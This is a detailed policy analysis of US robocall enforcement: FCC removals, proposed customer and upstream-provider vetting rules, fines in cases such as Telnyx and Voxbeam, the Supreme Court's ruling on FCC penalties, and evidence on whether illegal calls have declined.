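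The FCC has proposed letting staff hold back new filings that appear to be a removed provider's attempt to evade its removal. It also asked whether it should presume evasion when the companies share ownership, unless the new filer proves otherwise. It is considering barring owners, officers and managers for years or permanently. A bar on a person would be much harder to avoid than a bar on a company, provided that someone verifies the names in the filings.

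Stricter matching could also block honest companies. Two providers may share an office building, a software vendor or a filing consultant, and a legitimate company may buy a removed provider's equipment and customer accounts. The FCC asked how to tell such a purchase from evasion.

A removed provider can also get around an order without a new filing if another listed provider secretly accepts its calls and passes them on. Carriers must refuse calls that come *directly* from the removed provider, so the second provider is breaking the rules, but the next wholesaler sees only a supplier in good standing. The FCC can remove the second provider if it finds out.

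### Lawful customers and emergency calls

A removal order stops a provider's lawful calls along with its illegal ones. Suppose the dental clinic's small provider had simply missed the 2024 filing deadline. After its removal, other carriers would have had two business days to stop accepting its calls, and the clinic could then no longer have reached patients on other networks. The clinic might learn about the order only when its calls failed. The August 2025 orders required the FCC to notify the removed companies but did not require them to tell their customers. The orders also included no estimate of how many customers would lose service.

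Hamdani worried that intermediaries facing liability would choose to turn away lawful customers. Under these orders, carriers must block all of a provider's calls, including lawful ones. The harm to lawful callers is easier to justify when the provider mostly serves scammers than when it has only failed to update a form.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to require providers facing removal or blocking to warn their customers. It asked whether to delay the cutoff so that customers could find another provider, though a delay would also give illegal callers time to move. Warning everyone affected is harder when the removed company is a wholesaler, because its customers may be resellers whose own subscribers have never heard of it. Downstream carriers might be able to identify some of these subscribers, but privacy law may limit the use of customer information to contact them. The FCC also asked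 whether a removed carrier must seek permission before ending service, as the Communications Act generally requires when a carrier discontinues service to a community.

Emergency calls remain exempt from blocking after a removal order, so a carrier can't shut off its connection to the removed provider if emergency calls still use it. The exemption does not cover a patient's call to a doctor or a clinic's call with urgent test results.

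### The right to be heard

Every removal so far has followed at least one written notice and a chance to respond. This reflects the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. Its rules on revoking licenses treat willful violations differently from others, so the FCC must find willfulness before it uses the shorter procedure.

Notice does not always reach the right person. In the mass removals, the FCC notified companies by email and in the Federal Register. A company that had neglected its entry for years may also have left an old email address in it, so the companies most likely to have a deficient filing were also among the most likely to miss the warning. The later readmissions corrected some of these removals, but only after the companies had lost their connections.

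The FCC is now considering a procedure for removing providers without first letting them respond, in cases of egregious conduct or urgent threats to the public. A provider would receive an order that took effect after perhaps five days and could ask for reconsideration afterwards. This would work well against a shell company running a scam campaign. It would be much riskier for a company that someone had impersonated, since the FCC has already found a filing that contained an unrelated person's details.

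The FCC has also not settled the standard of fault. In 2023 it declined to make providers liable whenever they "knew or should have known" that a call was illegal, because it considered that standard unrealistic and disruptive to the market. It has now asked whether to reconsider, whether one unanswered traceback should be enough for removal, and whether traceback evidence should count only against providers that originate calls or bring them in from abroad. If the FCC adopts that limit, a wholesaler in the middle of the call path could appear in hundreds of tracebacks without facing removal on that evidence.

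Few of the providers removed so far have defended themselves. Belthrough and One Eye did not answer the orders against them, SK Teleco responded inadequately to its notice and then stopped responding, and the companies in the mass removals neither corrected their filings nor gave a sufficient explanation. The Bureau can decide a case easily when the provider doesn't respond. If a provider answered every letter, blamed a former customer and blocked the listed calls, the Bureau would have to show that the provider's safeguards were inadequate, and the current rules do little to define adequate safeguards.

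## 2024–2026: What a provider must check, and what failure costs it

Since 2020 the FCC has required originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls without specifying what those measures are. A provider facing a penalty can therefore argue that its safeguards were good enough. In 2026, after several cases had exposed this weakness, the FCC proposed detailed lists of checks.

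### Lingo, Telnyx and the unknown customer

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received robocalls imitating President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom had wrongly graded the calls A. The FCC charged Lingo with signing the calls incorrectly, so the agency did not have to prove that Lingo knew what the recording contained. Lingo objected that the FCC was applying new rules retroactively, but settled in August 2024 for $1 million.

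Lingo also promised to investigate its customers, on terms described in the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). It must obtain each customer's legal name, place of formation and business address, records confirming all three, and proof of good standing no more than six months old. It must also get any tax or registration number, a working telephone number, the name of an authorised representative, and evidence, such as a website or shop front, that the business does what it claims. The settlement bound only Lingo, but it was the clearest indication yet to other providers of what the FCC wanted.

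Telnyx, which sells internet calling services to businesses, is contesting a similar charge. According to its brief to the Supreme Court (Telnyx, 2026), someone using the name "MarioCop" began placing calls through two new Telnyx accounts on February 6, 2024. The caller claimed to be from an FCC "Fraud Prevention Team" and reached more than a dozen FCC staff members and some of their relatives. Telnyx says it blocked both accounts within 17 hours of the first call and reported the incident to the FCC.

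A year later the FCC proposed fining a voice provider $4,492,500. *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls this the first enforcement action to allege violations of the know-your-customer rules. The law firm HWG concluded from the FCC's notice that a provider must corroborate at least some of what a customer tells it and investigate any discrepancies. It also concluded that catching and blocking illegal calls quickly would not excuse a provider that had skipped these checks.

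Telnyx told the FCC that it had met or exceeded the rule's requirements and that the FCC was rewriting the rule to impose strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how careful the provider was. It also complained that it had not received fair notice. That complaint has some merit, because the rule does not mention corroboration and the FCC had said that providers could comply in various ways. But the rule does require a provider to know its customers, and nobody could identify MarioCop. Telnyx points out that even the FCC failed to do so, despite its subpoenas and Telnyx's cooperation. The caller may have been skilled at hiding, but the failure also suggests that Telnyx had not collected enough reliable information to find its own customer.

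The proposed fine was still pending when Telnyx filed its brief in February 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled since. Telnyx says it has already lost many customers and substantial revenue. The Industry Traceback Group suspended Telnyx's membership for about a year. National Law Review's *TELNYX TELLS FCC TO BACK OFF* (2025) reported that Telnyx objected in December 2025 when the FCC listed its case among actions against "bad actors". The FCC kept the wording. An accusation can therefore be expensive for an established provider even if the FCC never collects the fine.

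### Carriers that had been warned

Nobody alleges that Telnyx knew about MarioCop's plans, but a provider's knowledge is central to the suit that 49 attorneys general brought against Avid Telecom in May 2023. They alleged that Avid had carried more than 7.5 billion calls to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, and that the Industry Traceback Group had notified it at least 329 times about suspect traffic. Some of their claims rest on the Telemarketing Sales Rule, under which deliberate ignorance is not a defence.

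The messages between Avid's chief executive and John Spiller are useful evidence of what Avid knew, but few investigators will find anything so candid. Without such messages, a wholesaler can say that it carries calls for many providers and treated each traceback as an isolated problem. Avid says it complied with the law, and the suit does not appear to have reached a final judgment.

The SK Teleco case shows what can happen when wholesalers receive warnings but have no clear duty to act on them. Wholesalers kept taking SK Teleco's calls despite repeated tracebacks, according to the National Consumer Law Center. SK Teleco offered little defence before the FCC cut it off in June 2026. According to Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream*, the Enforcement Bureau stressed in that case that originating and gateway providers have "critical obligations" to police their networks.

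The carriers that took SK Teleco's calls already had a duty to know their upstream provider, but the rule's undefined terms would have made a breach hard to prove. The FCC did not mention a penalty for any of those carriers when it discussed SK Teleco in May 2026. By contrast, Telnyx faces a fine of nearly $4.5 million, even though it blocked its caller within 17 hours.

The case against Voxbeam shows that a precise rule is easier to enforce. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) describes how Voxbeam, a Florida wholesaler, accepted 60,873 calls from a Czech provider, Axfone, between March 31 and April 2, 2025. Many of the calls displayed the numbers of large US banks. Axfone had never appeared in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so Voxbeam was not allowed to accept its calls to US customers if they displayed US numbers. The FCC did not have to show that Voxbeam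 knew the calls were fraudulent or that its general safeguards were poor.

Voxbeam had accepted Axfone as a customer in 2012, long before the database existed. The account had carried no calls since November 2018, and Voxbeam had no procedure for checking dormant customers against the database. Voxbeam blocked the traffic less than a day after the first traceback request, and says it then blocked more than 200,000 further attempts. The FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine. Voxbeam says it now watches for old accounts that suddenly become active, a sensible precaution that the database rule does not mention.

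### The May 2026 proposal for upstream providers

In May 2026 the FCC proposed a detailed version of the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) duty, divided into information collection, compliance review, verification, monitoring and responsive action. Under the proposal, a carrier would take these steps before signing or renewing a contract with an upstream provider, and again whenever it received relevant new information about that provider.

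Suppose the small VoIP provider that serves the Florida warranty firm asks the first wholesaler to carry its calls. The wholesaler would start by collecting information directly from the provider:

- its legal name, any names it has used in the past three years, and a real business address rather than a mailbox or virtual office;
- its bank, billing address and forms of payment;
- its principals' names, citizenship and copies of their government identification, and details of anyone who owns at least 10%;
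- investigations or enforcement actions in the past five years involving the company, its leaders, or other companies they have led;
- the services it sells, the customers it serves, and whether another carrier has refused or dropped it.

If the provider cannot supply something, it would have to explain why. To review the provider's compliance, the wholesaler would then read its database filing, confirm that it has an SPC token if it claims to sign calls, and look for enforcement actions and national-security listings. Even reading the filing would be an improvement. According to Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for 'Intentionally' Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, the fraud investigator Tom Walker found that Chase Tech had filed a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its robocall mitigation plan. The company's named contact was a victim of identity theft.

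Verification is meant to catch this kind of impersonation. The wholesaler would test the provider's phone numbers and email addresses, speak with at least one owner or leader, and look for signs of a false identity, such as staff photographs copied from elsewhere or a recently created website. It would also compare the provider with its current and former customers, since a shared address or owner might mean that a company it had recently dropped was returning. A determined impostor could still pass by hiring someone to take the phone call, but setting up each new company would cost more.

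After the calls began, the wholesaler would have to monitor them with analytical software and keep checking the provider's status. The FCC asked whether it should specify what to measure. An industry code from the i3Forum, an association of international carriers, suggests several measurements, including average call length, the proportion of very short calls, and the share of attempted calls that people answer. The wholesaler can calculate all of these from its own records without knowing what anyone said.

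Finally, the wholesaler would have to refuse or end service to a provider that was missing from the database, sent IP calls without an SPC token, or had lost its authority to provide service. It would also have to drop any provider that it learned had no system for keeping its own customers within the law. In less obvious cases, it would weigh all the evidence. It would give the provider written reasons, at least five business days in advance if it was disconnecting an existing customer, and keep its records for at least four years.

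The FCC also asked whether to allow up to 30 days for evaluating new evidence and acting on it. This could be a serious weakness, because a provider sending 17 million calls a day, the rate North Carolina's attorney general found at Articul8, could send about 510 million calls in 30 days. ZipDX suggested that the FCC consider requiring a cutoff within 72 hours if the upstream provider does not definitively resolve the problem.

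### What a reasonable carrier would do

In cases that call for judgment, the FCC would apply an "objectively reasonable" test, based on what the evidence supports rather than what the wholesaler says it believed. The wholesaler would have to refuse a provider unless it had a reasonable basis for concluding that the provider was genuine. It would have to refuse a genuine provider over its traffic only if it had a reasonable basis for concluding that the provider was sending, enabling or likely to send illegal calls.

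For example, if the VoIP provider's owner would not take a call and its address belonged to a mail-forwarding service, the wholesaler would probably have to turn the provider away, even without evidence of illegal calls. If the provider were clearly genuine, one disputed traceback might not require a cutoff, but a series of tracebacks about the same scam probably would. The carriers that kept taking SK Teleco's calls would have struggled to defend that choice under this test.

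The FCC has proposed protecting carriers from liability under the Communications Act and FCC rules when they make an objectively reasonable decision to refuse or end service. This protection would matter because carriers have traditionally had a duty to connect calls. It would not cover claims under state contract law. The FCC thinks most carriers' contracts already let them disconnect a customer that breaks the law, but it asked whether it could and should extend the protection to those claims.

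This protection applies only to refusals, so it gives a cautious wholesaler another reason to turn away a small provider it finds hard to assess. The FCC also raised the possibility of a safe harbor for accepting calls from a provider with an SPC token. It would cover only the checks the Governance Authority did before issuing the token, and the FCC worries that wholesalers relying on it would lack the information they need to monitor their customers.

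The FCC left open the standard of fault, which would determine what the government has to prove. It asked whether to hold a carrier accountable if the carrier "knew or should have known" that an upstream provider was using its network for illegal calls, and whether this test should add to the required checks or replace them.

| Test | What the government would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|
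| Knowledge | The provider knew of the violation or deliberately avoided knowing | In force under the Telemarketing Sales Rule |
| Knew or should have known | A careful provider would have realised that the calls were illegal | Under consideration |
| Objectively reasonable decision | The evidence would have led a reasonable provider to refuse service | Proposed for upstream providers |
| Effective measures | The provider's measures were not effective; whether one illegal call proves this is disputed | In force for end customers; proposed for upstream providers |

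A "should have known" standard would probably suit wholesalers best, because they receive tracebacks and can see unusual calling patterns even if they never learn who the caller is. It resembles the negligence standard that Hamdani suggested. But carriers would have to wait for the FCC to decide cases to learn what they should have noticed, while the list of checks would give them more guidance at the start.

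The proposal leaves some of the uncertainty that Telnyx complained about. The FCC would apply the "affirmative, effective measures" standard to upstream providers and no longer limit the duty to high volumes of illegal traffic, explaining that carriers must "prevent all illegal calls". It also says its list of checks is not exhaustive. A wholesaler could therefore complete every listed check and still face a penalty for an illegal call it had no practical way to recognise. The FCC could avoid this by saying that a carrier satisfies the duty if it completes the checks and responds reasonably to the evidence.

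### The April 2026 proposal for end customers

The FCC was more tentative about what originating providers must learn about the people and businesses placing calls. In the know-your-customer (KYC) notice it adopted on April 30, 2026, it proposed a fine of $2,500 per call but mostly asked questions about the checks.

The FCC asked whether providers should obtain a name, physical address, government-issued identification number and second telephone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers might also have to state what they will use the service for, give the IP address from which they will place calls, and supply corporate records. The FCC tentatively concluded that certain warning signs should prompt a closer look, including a virtual office, a newly created website or payment in cryptocurrency. It modelled these ideas on the rules for banks, which must identify anyone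 opening an account and keep the information for five years after the account closes. Phone companies might have to keep their customers' information for four years.

These checks would do more to stop a caller who needs to hide than one who doesn't. The Florida warranty firm could be a registered company with a real office and owner, and it could truthfully say that its purpose is marketing. It would pass every identity check even if nobody had consented to its recorded calls. The provider would need to monitor the firm's traffic to detect the problem, though investigators could at least find the firm afterwards.

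The FCC said it would be stricter about upstream providers than about ordinary customers because there are far fewer of them. The database contained 10,872 filings in April 2026, whereas Americans had about 471 million retail phone connections in mid-2024. Each carrier deals directly with only a small share of the other providers, so it can spend more time on each one. The FCC also expects providers to understand requests for information better than ordinary customers would.

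Under the KYUP proposal, carriers could pay a specialist to do the checks but would remain responsible for them. For KYC, the Cloud Communications Alliance suggested letting an originating provider rely on checks that another company had already done, but the FCC declined because this might create a loophole. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) notes that the FCC asked whether to offer a safe harbor to providers that use effective AI systems or accredited identity-checking companies.

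Neither proposal was final when Mintz reviewed them in mid-2026. Reply comments on the KYC proposal were due July 27. The FCC proposed that the KYUP rules take effect no sooner than a year after a final order is published, so wholesalers would not have to make the new checks before the second half of 2027.

### What $2,500 a call would mean

If people answer a quarter of the calls in a modest campaign of 100,000 illegal calls, and the provider bills 12 seconds for each answered call, it can charge for 5,000 minutes. At the wholesale rate of a penny a minute, that is $50. An originating provider charges more than the wholesale rate, but even at ten times that rate it would take in only $500. The base fine would be $250 million, at $2,500 per call.

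The FCC is unlikely to seek the full amount in most cases, since it has to show that each call it counts broke the rule. It verified and charged for only 2,250 of Voxbeam's 60,873 calls. At $2,500 each, these came to $5.625 million, which the FCC cut by 20% because Voxbeam had blocked the traffic promptly, according to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider*. Charging for every call would have come to more than $152 million. Telnyx's proposed fine is equivalent to 1,797 calls at the same rate.

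Even the reduced fine against Voxbeam is thousands of times what it probably earned from the calls. If all 60,873 had lasted a full minute, they would have brought in about $609 at a penny a minute. A provider that has assets and expects to stay in business would do better to check its customers than to risk such a fine.

Fines are much less of a threat to a shell company with no money. The FCC collected only $6,790 of the telemarketing fines it imposed from 2015 to 2019. Most of those fines were against callers, and carriers may be easier to collect from, as the Lingo settlement suggests. But a company that exists for one campaign can't pay $1 million or $250 million, so raising the fine would mainly affect providers that can pay.

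The chance of a penalty matters too. Commsrisk, which is strongly critical of the FCC, reported that the agency referred only one robocall crime to the Attorney General in 2024. It also quoted Walker's analysis of 49 providers that had each received more than five traceback requests and reportedly failed to answer at least 85% of them. The FCC had removed 31 of them from its database, after an average of two years, and the other 18 were still in good standing. Walker acknowledges that the FCC may have had unpublished reasons for not acting, but these providers were not hard to identify.

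Exclusion is a more credible threat than a fine to a company that cannot pay. A shell company with no assets to seize still loses its revenue when it is removed, although its owners may start another.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on FCC fines

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC may continue to issue fines without a jury, but made clear that nobody has to pay one until the government wins in court. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the decision.

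The case arose from FCC fines totalling about $196 million against AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. The carriers had sold customers' location data to companies that resold it, and the FCC found that the carriers had failed to protect the data. They argued that the fines violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases. The Supreme Court had held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. FCC Commissioner Nathan Simington voted against the proposed Telnyx fine because he believed *Jarkesy* barred it.

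The Court distinguished the FCC's fines from those in *Jarkesy* by eight votes to one. The Securities and Exchange Commission could collect its penalties by taking wages or tax refunds, but the FCC cannot enforce payment itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Department of Justice has five years to sue and must prove the case to a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. No interest accrues until the government wins, and until then the FCC may not use the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury right but would have returned the carriers' money because they had paid believing they had to.

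The ruling preserves the FCC's power to issue robocall fines but may make them harder to collect. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may refuse to pay and wait to be sued. The Department of Justice has seldom pursued the robocall fines that the FCC refers to it, so waiting could be a good strategy for a provider that does not mind bad publicity.

The publicity from the notice may hurt Telnyx more than paying the penalty would. Under the KYUP proposal, a wholesaler's compliance review would include preliminary enforcement actions, and the FCC specifically lists notices like the one Telnyx received. Such a notice would not automatically require the wholesaler to disconnect a provider, but a cautious wholesaler might count it heavily against the provider long before any jury considered the evidence.

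### Cost, privacy and unfair refusals

Phone companies have objected to the cost of both proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reported calls for caution before the FCC adopted the KYC notice. National Law Review's *FCC's KYUP FNPRM Signals a Further Shift Toward Prescriptive Robocall Compliance Obligations* (2026) describes criticism of that notice's breadth, complexity and compliance costs. The burden would be heaviest for small providers, which have fewer staff to share the work. A wholesaler with 50 upstream customers would have to review all of them within six months of the KYUP rules taking effect, unless it had already done so under the new rules.

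The FCC replies that responsible providers already do much of this and that careless ones should pay to catch up. A provider could prepare one set of documents and send it to every wholesaler it uses. A rural phone company that serves only its own subscribers would have no upstream providers to vet for those subscribers' calls. These answers are reasonable, but the FCC has not estimated what the checks would cost and has asked the industry for figures. It also asked, citing the trade group WISPA, whether lighter KYC checks would suit small providers whose customers rarely make large numbers of calls.

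The privacy objection is that the rules would create large new stores of identity documents and financial details. A thief who broke into a small provider's records could impersonate its customers, perhaps to open accounts for more illegal calls. The FCC has said it does not want to require companies to collect sensitive data "without corresponding safeguards", but it asked what those safeguards should be rather than proposing any. It could reduce the risk by requiring providers to collect detailed records only from high-volume callers. That would spare most households, though the FCC would first have to define high volume.

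A wholesaler could also misuse the KYUP checks to take customers from a small provider whose calls it carries. If it sells phone service to the same businesses, it could demand information about the provider's customers, declare the answers unsatisfactory and then offer those customers its own service. The FCC intends the objectively reasonable test to prevent this, and it asked whether to penalise carriers that abuse the checks.

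The FCC has not proposed a way for a rejected provider to appeal. It believes companies can settle such disputes themselves, though it asked whether they need a formal process. Large providers with several wholesalers probably can settle them, but a small provider that depends on one might have only five business days to persuade it to reconsider or find another route for its customers' calls. Any new wholesaler would have to ask why the last one had dropped the provider.

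## Did illegal calls fall?

The FCC's proposed checks would cost phone companies money and shut out some lawful customers. They would be easier to accept if the duties already in force have reduced illegal calls, but nobody counts illegal calls directly. A recorded sales call is legal if the recipient agreed to it in writing, and a phone app cannot detect that agreement. Analysts instead use complaints, reported losses, calls that reach decoy phone lines, and estimates of all robocalls.

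### Robocall volume

YouMail publishes the best-known robocall estimates. Its *Historical Robocalls By Time* (2024) gives monthly figures from June 2015 to September 2024, which the company extrapolates from the tens of millions of calls its users receive each month. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* and ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) report YouMail's later totals. The table's scam shares are YouMail estimates collected by the National Consumer Law Center (2022), and the last column multiplies them by the totals.

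| Period | Robocalls (billions) | Share YouMail considered scams | Scam robocalls (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47.8 | 37% | 17.7 |
| 2019 | 58.5 | 44% | 25.8 |
| 2020 | 45.9 | 46% | 21.1 |
| 2021 | 50.5 | 42% | 21.2 |
| 2022 | 50.4 | not given | |
| 2023 | 55.0 | not given | |
| 2024 | 52.8 | not given | |
| 2025 | 52.5 | not given | |
| 12 months to July 2026 | 48.7 | not given | |

The trend depends on the starting year. Americans received about 10% fewer robocalls in 2025 than in 2019, the year Congress passed the TRACED Act, but 14% more than in 2020 and 10% more than in 2018. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put volume in 2026 roughly 13% below the year before. But the July total of 4.35 billion was the highest in a year and about the same as in July 2025.

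Other companies' estimates differ in size but can show the same trend. TNS (2022) counted 34.9 billion robocalls in the first half of 2022, over 40% more than YouMail's 24.3 billion, yet both figures were 8% lower than a year earlier. TNS attributed part of the drop to call signing by the largest carriers and to enforcement. But YouMail's estimate for the second half of 2022 was 8% higher than a year earlier, which left the total for the year level with 2021.

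These totals include pharmacy reminders and school announcements, so the scam share matters more. TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026* (2026), which uses YouMail's data, puts that share at 27% in July, up from 24% in June. That is about 1.2 billion scam robocalls in July, compared with a monthly average of 2.1 billion in 2019. This drop is the most encouraging figure in the volume data, but it depends on one company's judgement of which calls are scams, and YouMail may have sorted calls differently in the two years.

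The trend is worse if telemarketing calls are included. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report by Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, found that spam robocalls had reached a six-year high. Scam and telemarketing robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month from January to September 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024, according to CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* (2025). YouMail's total hardly changed between those years, so it doesn't show this increase. By July 2026, scam and telemarketing robocalls had fallen back to 2.13 billion a month.

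Neither category matches the legal definition of an illegal call. YouMail might count the Florida firm's warranty pitch as telemarketing whether or not recipients had agreed to hear it.

### Complaints and losses

The FTC collects complaints about unwanted calls through the National Do Not Call Registry. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), a study by employees of the communications company Infobip, gives totals of 2.12 million complaints in 2023, 2.09 million in 2024 and more than 2.6 million in 2025. The share about robocalls also grew, from 52.7% in 2024 to 61.2% in 2025, so robocall complaints rose by about 45%, to 1.6 million.

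Complaints had been higher still in the first years after the TRACED Act. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) covers 13.7 million FTC complaints made between February 2020 and May 2024, an average of about 8,800 a day. The 2023 total averages only 5,800 a day, so if the two sets of FTC data are comparable, complaints must have fallen considerably before then. By 2025 they had risen again, to about 7,100 a day.

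A complaint shows that a call annoyed someone enough to report it. People who no longer answer unknown numbers may have less to complain about, and those who think complaining is pointless may stop. In the complaints that Prasad and colleagues could match to calls on decoy lines, the most common subjects were "other" and a dropped call or missing message, neither of which helps separate frauds from nuisances. The FCC describes illegal robocalls as its top consumer complaint, but they could remain so even if their number fell sharply.

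Reported losses are rising. According to Altwlkany and colleagues, people told the FTC they lost $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025. The median loss was $1,835, compared with $1,400 in 2022 and $1,200 in 2021. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) cites an average loss of $3,973 in the first half of 2026, but that figure can't be compared with the medians because a few very large losses can greatly raise an average.

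The loss figures include frauds by live callers, whose calls are not legally robocalls, and leave out victims who tell nobody. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 survey that put a year's losses to phone scams at nearly $40 billion, about 36 times the losses people reported to the FTC for 2025. A survey can overstate the total if a few respondents claim huge losses, but the difference is large enough that a change in how many victims report could hide any real trend. Losses can also rise while calls fall if criminals choose their targets better.

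### Decoy phone lines

Researchers avoid some of these problems by keeping phone numbers that belong to nobody and recording who calls. Prasad and colleagues at North Carolina State University did this from April 2019 to May 2024 and received more than ten million calls. They concluded that unsolicited calls had fallen by 25% to 50%, and said they could not attribute the decline to any single factor.

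Their totals suggest a fall at the top of that range or slightly beyond it. The lines received about 220,000 calls a month through October 2021 and about 105,000 a month after that. Between the same two periods, YouMail's monthly average rose by 2%, from 4.26 billion to 4.34 billion.

One reason for the difference is that decoy lines get few of the robocalls people want, because no doctor, pharmacy or school has their numbers on file. YouMail's total could stay level if legal reminders became more common while unsolicited calls became rarer. The share of scam calls in YouMail's own data fell, which fits this explanation.

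Callers may also have learned to avoid the decoys. Altwlkany and colleagues ran their own decoy lines in 2025 and 2026, sometimes rejecting every call and sometimes answering with a warning that they were recording. They received far fewer calls when they answered, perhaps because the dialing software dropped numbers that answered this way. The North Carolina lines had answered about 2.3 million calls by 2024, so callers would have had many chances to identify and drop those numbers too.

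Also, only about a quarter of those answered calls contained enough sound for the researchers to work out what the caller wanted, so the count of calls to decoy numbers mainly measures dialing. It is still good evidence that automated dialing of random or bought numbers fell between 2019 and 2024. The study ended before complaints and spam robocalls increased in 2025.

### The car-warranty order

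National trends have too many causes to show much about any one rule. Looking at what happened to particular campaigns after the authorities acted against them is more useful. The largest such case is the car-warranty operation of 2022.

The operation belonged to Roy Cox Jr., Aaron Michael Jones, their companies in Panama, and associates abroad. On July 7, 2022, Ohio's attorney general sued them in federal court, and the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to eight providers that had carried the calls. Two weeks later the FCC (2022) ordered every US phone company to take all necessary steps to avoid carrying the operation's traffic.

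Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction* (2022) reported YouMail's finding that car-warranty robocalls fell by 80% overall. YouMail's chief executive said that calls from Cox and Jones were close to zero, while warranty calls from other sellers continued. Robokiller, which also sells a call-blocking app, estimates in *2022 car warranty call trends* that Americans received nearly a billion warranty calls in the two months before the FCC acted. The table compares Robokiller's figures with YouMail's estimates for all robocalls.

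| Period in 2022 | Car-warranty robocalls | All robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| May and June, monthly average | just under 500 million | 4.16 billion |
| September | 7 million | 4.20 billion |
| October | 12 million | 4.57 billion |

Some of the decline came before the order. The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?* quotes YouMail as saying that by June 2022 earlier efforts had already reduced warranty calls from nearly 30 million a day. Robokiller's figure for the two months before the order comes to about 16 million a day. If the two companies' estimates are comparable, calls had dropped by almost half before July. The Industry Traceback Group had been tracing the operation's calls until mid-June, so pressure on providers may also have contributed to the earlier fall.

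Unlike most of the FCC's later orders, this one named the callers and bound every carrier. Cox and Jones could not escape it by switching providers, because any new provider would have been bound too. Robokiller's October figure suggests that three months later they had not found a way around the order, at least not with the same pitch. They could have switched to a different product, which a count of warranty calls would not show.

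The order's effect is hard to separate from that of the lawsuit, which arrived at the same time and threatened the callers themselves. Techdirt counts 22 defendants in the wider action by the FCC and the states, including both robocallers and VoIP companies. The case therefore shows that authorities can stop a very large campaign by pursuing the callers and all their carriers together. It is weaker evidence about the everyday duty to know one's customers, which had not stopped the same operation from placing more than eight billion calls in four years. Robokiller notes that the FTC had already banned Cox in 2013.

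The change barely showed in the national total. The total fell by 11.9% in July 2022, and TransNexus' *Robocalls down in July* listed the tracebacks, the lawsuit and the FCC's actions as likely causes. YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in July* (2022) attributed the drop mainly to the Independence Day holiday and two extra weekend days. The total rose by 17.4% in August, and YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Just Under 4.5 Billion Robocalls in August* (2022) called it the highest monthly total since March 2021.

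Other robocalls had more than replaced the missing warranty calls, but the new calls may have come from different people and may have been legal. The midterm elections were approaching, and YouMail's *Robocalls Top 50.3 Billion in 2022, Matching 2021 Call Volumes* (2023) attributed part of December's decline to the end of election calls.

### The FTC's letters to gateway providers

Prasad and colleagues tested a larger group of campaigns. In Project Point of No Entry, the FTC took 31 actions against gateway providers and published recordings of 1,353 calls that investigators had traced between December 2020 and October 2023. The researchers compared these recordings with the calls on their decoy lines, treating calls with identical or nearly identical audio as one campaign.

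The FTC's targets accounted for 5.5% of the calls to decoy lines that the researchers could group into campaigns. About 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped after the FTC acted. In 2024, the targeted campaigns accounted for only 53 of the 9,548 grouped calls to the North Carolina lines. Their share was 1.4% on a second, commercially run set of decoy lines.

The researchers do not give a comparison with campaigns that the FTC left alone, which the 99% figure needs because many robocall campaigns end quickly anyway. Callers often leave a callback number, and more than half of these numbers appeared on the decoy lines for less than a day. The definition of a campaign also affects the figure, because a caller who records a new script counts as having stopped one campaign and started another.

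On the other hand, the campaigns the FTC pursued were long-running. The researchers found 101 of them on their decoy lines, and 96 of those had appeared there an average of 387 days before the first traced call in the FTC's files. It is unlikely that nearly all of them happened to end around the time the FTC wrote to their carriers. The letters probably stopped many of them, though some callers may have resumed with new recordings.

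A campaign could run for more than a year before an investigator traced the call that the FTC later used, and the enforcement letter came later still. Some callers had also prepared for being cut off by using several carriers. Campaigns used 1.62 carriers on average, but one that threatened to disconnect people's electricity within 30 minutes used ten, and another that impersonated Amazon used five. Most of the campaigns that survived into 2024 impersonated Amazon.

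### Other explanations

The pandemic caused the largest drop in the series. YouMail's estimate fell from 4.8 billion calls in February 2020 to 2.9 billion in April, and YouMail's *Americans Hit by Just Under 46 Billion Robocalls in 2020* (2021) connects the year's 22% decline with lockdowns. The main provider duties took effect only in 2021, so they cannot explain the drop. Comparisons of recent years with 2019 need to allow for this earlier fall.

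Blocking apps can hide calls from people without stopping callers from dialing. Nomorobo's *Annual report 2025* (2026) says the company blocked 86 million unwanted robocalls for its customers in 2025, including 13 million it considered malicious. The 86 million is less than 0.2% of YouMail's estimated total for the year, so one app of this size makes little difference nationally. Blocking by carriers could matter more, because YouMail extrapolates from calls that reach its users. If carriers block more calls inside their networks, YouMail's estimate may fall even though callers dial as often as before.

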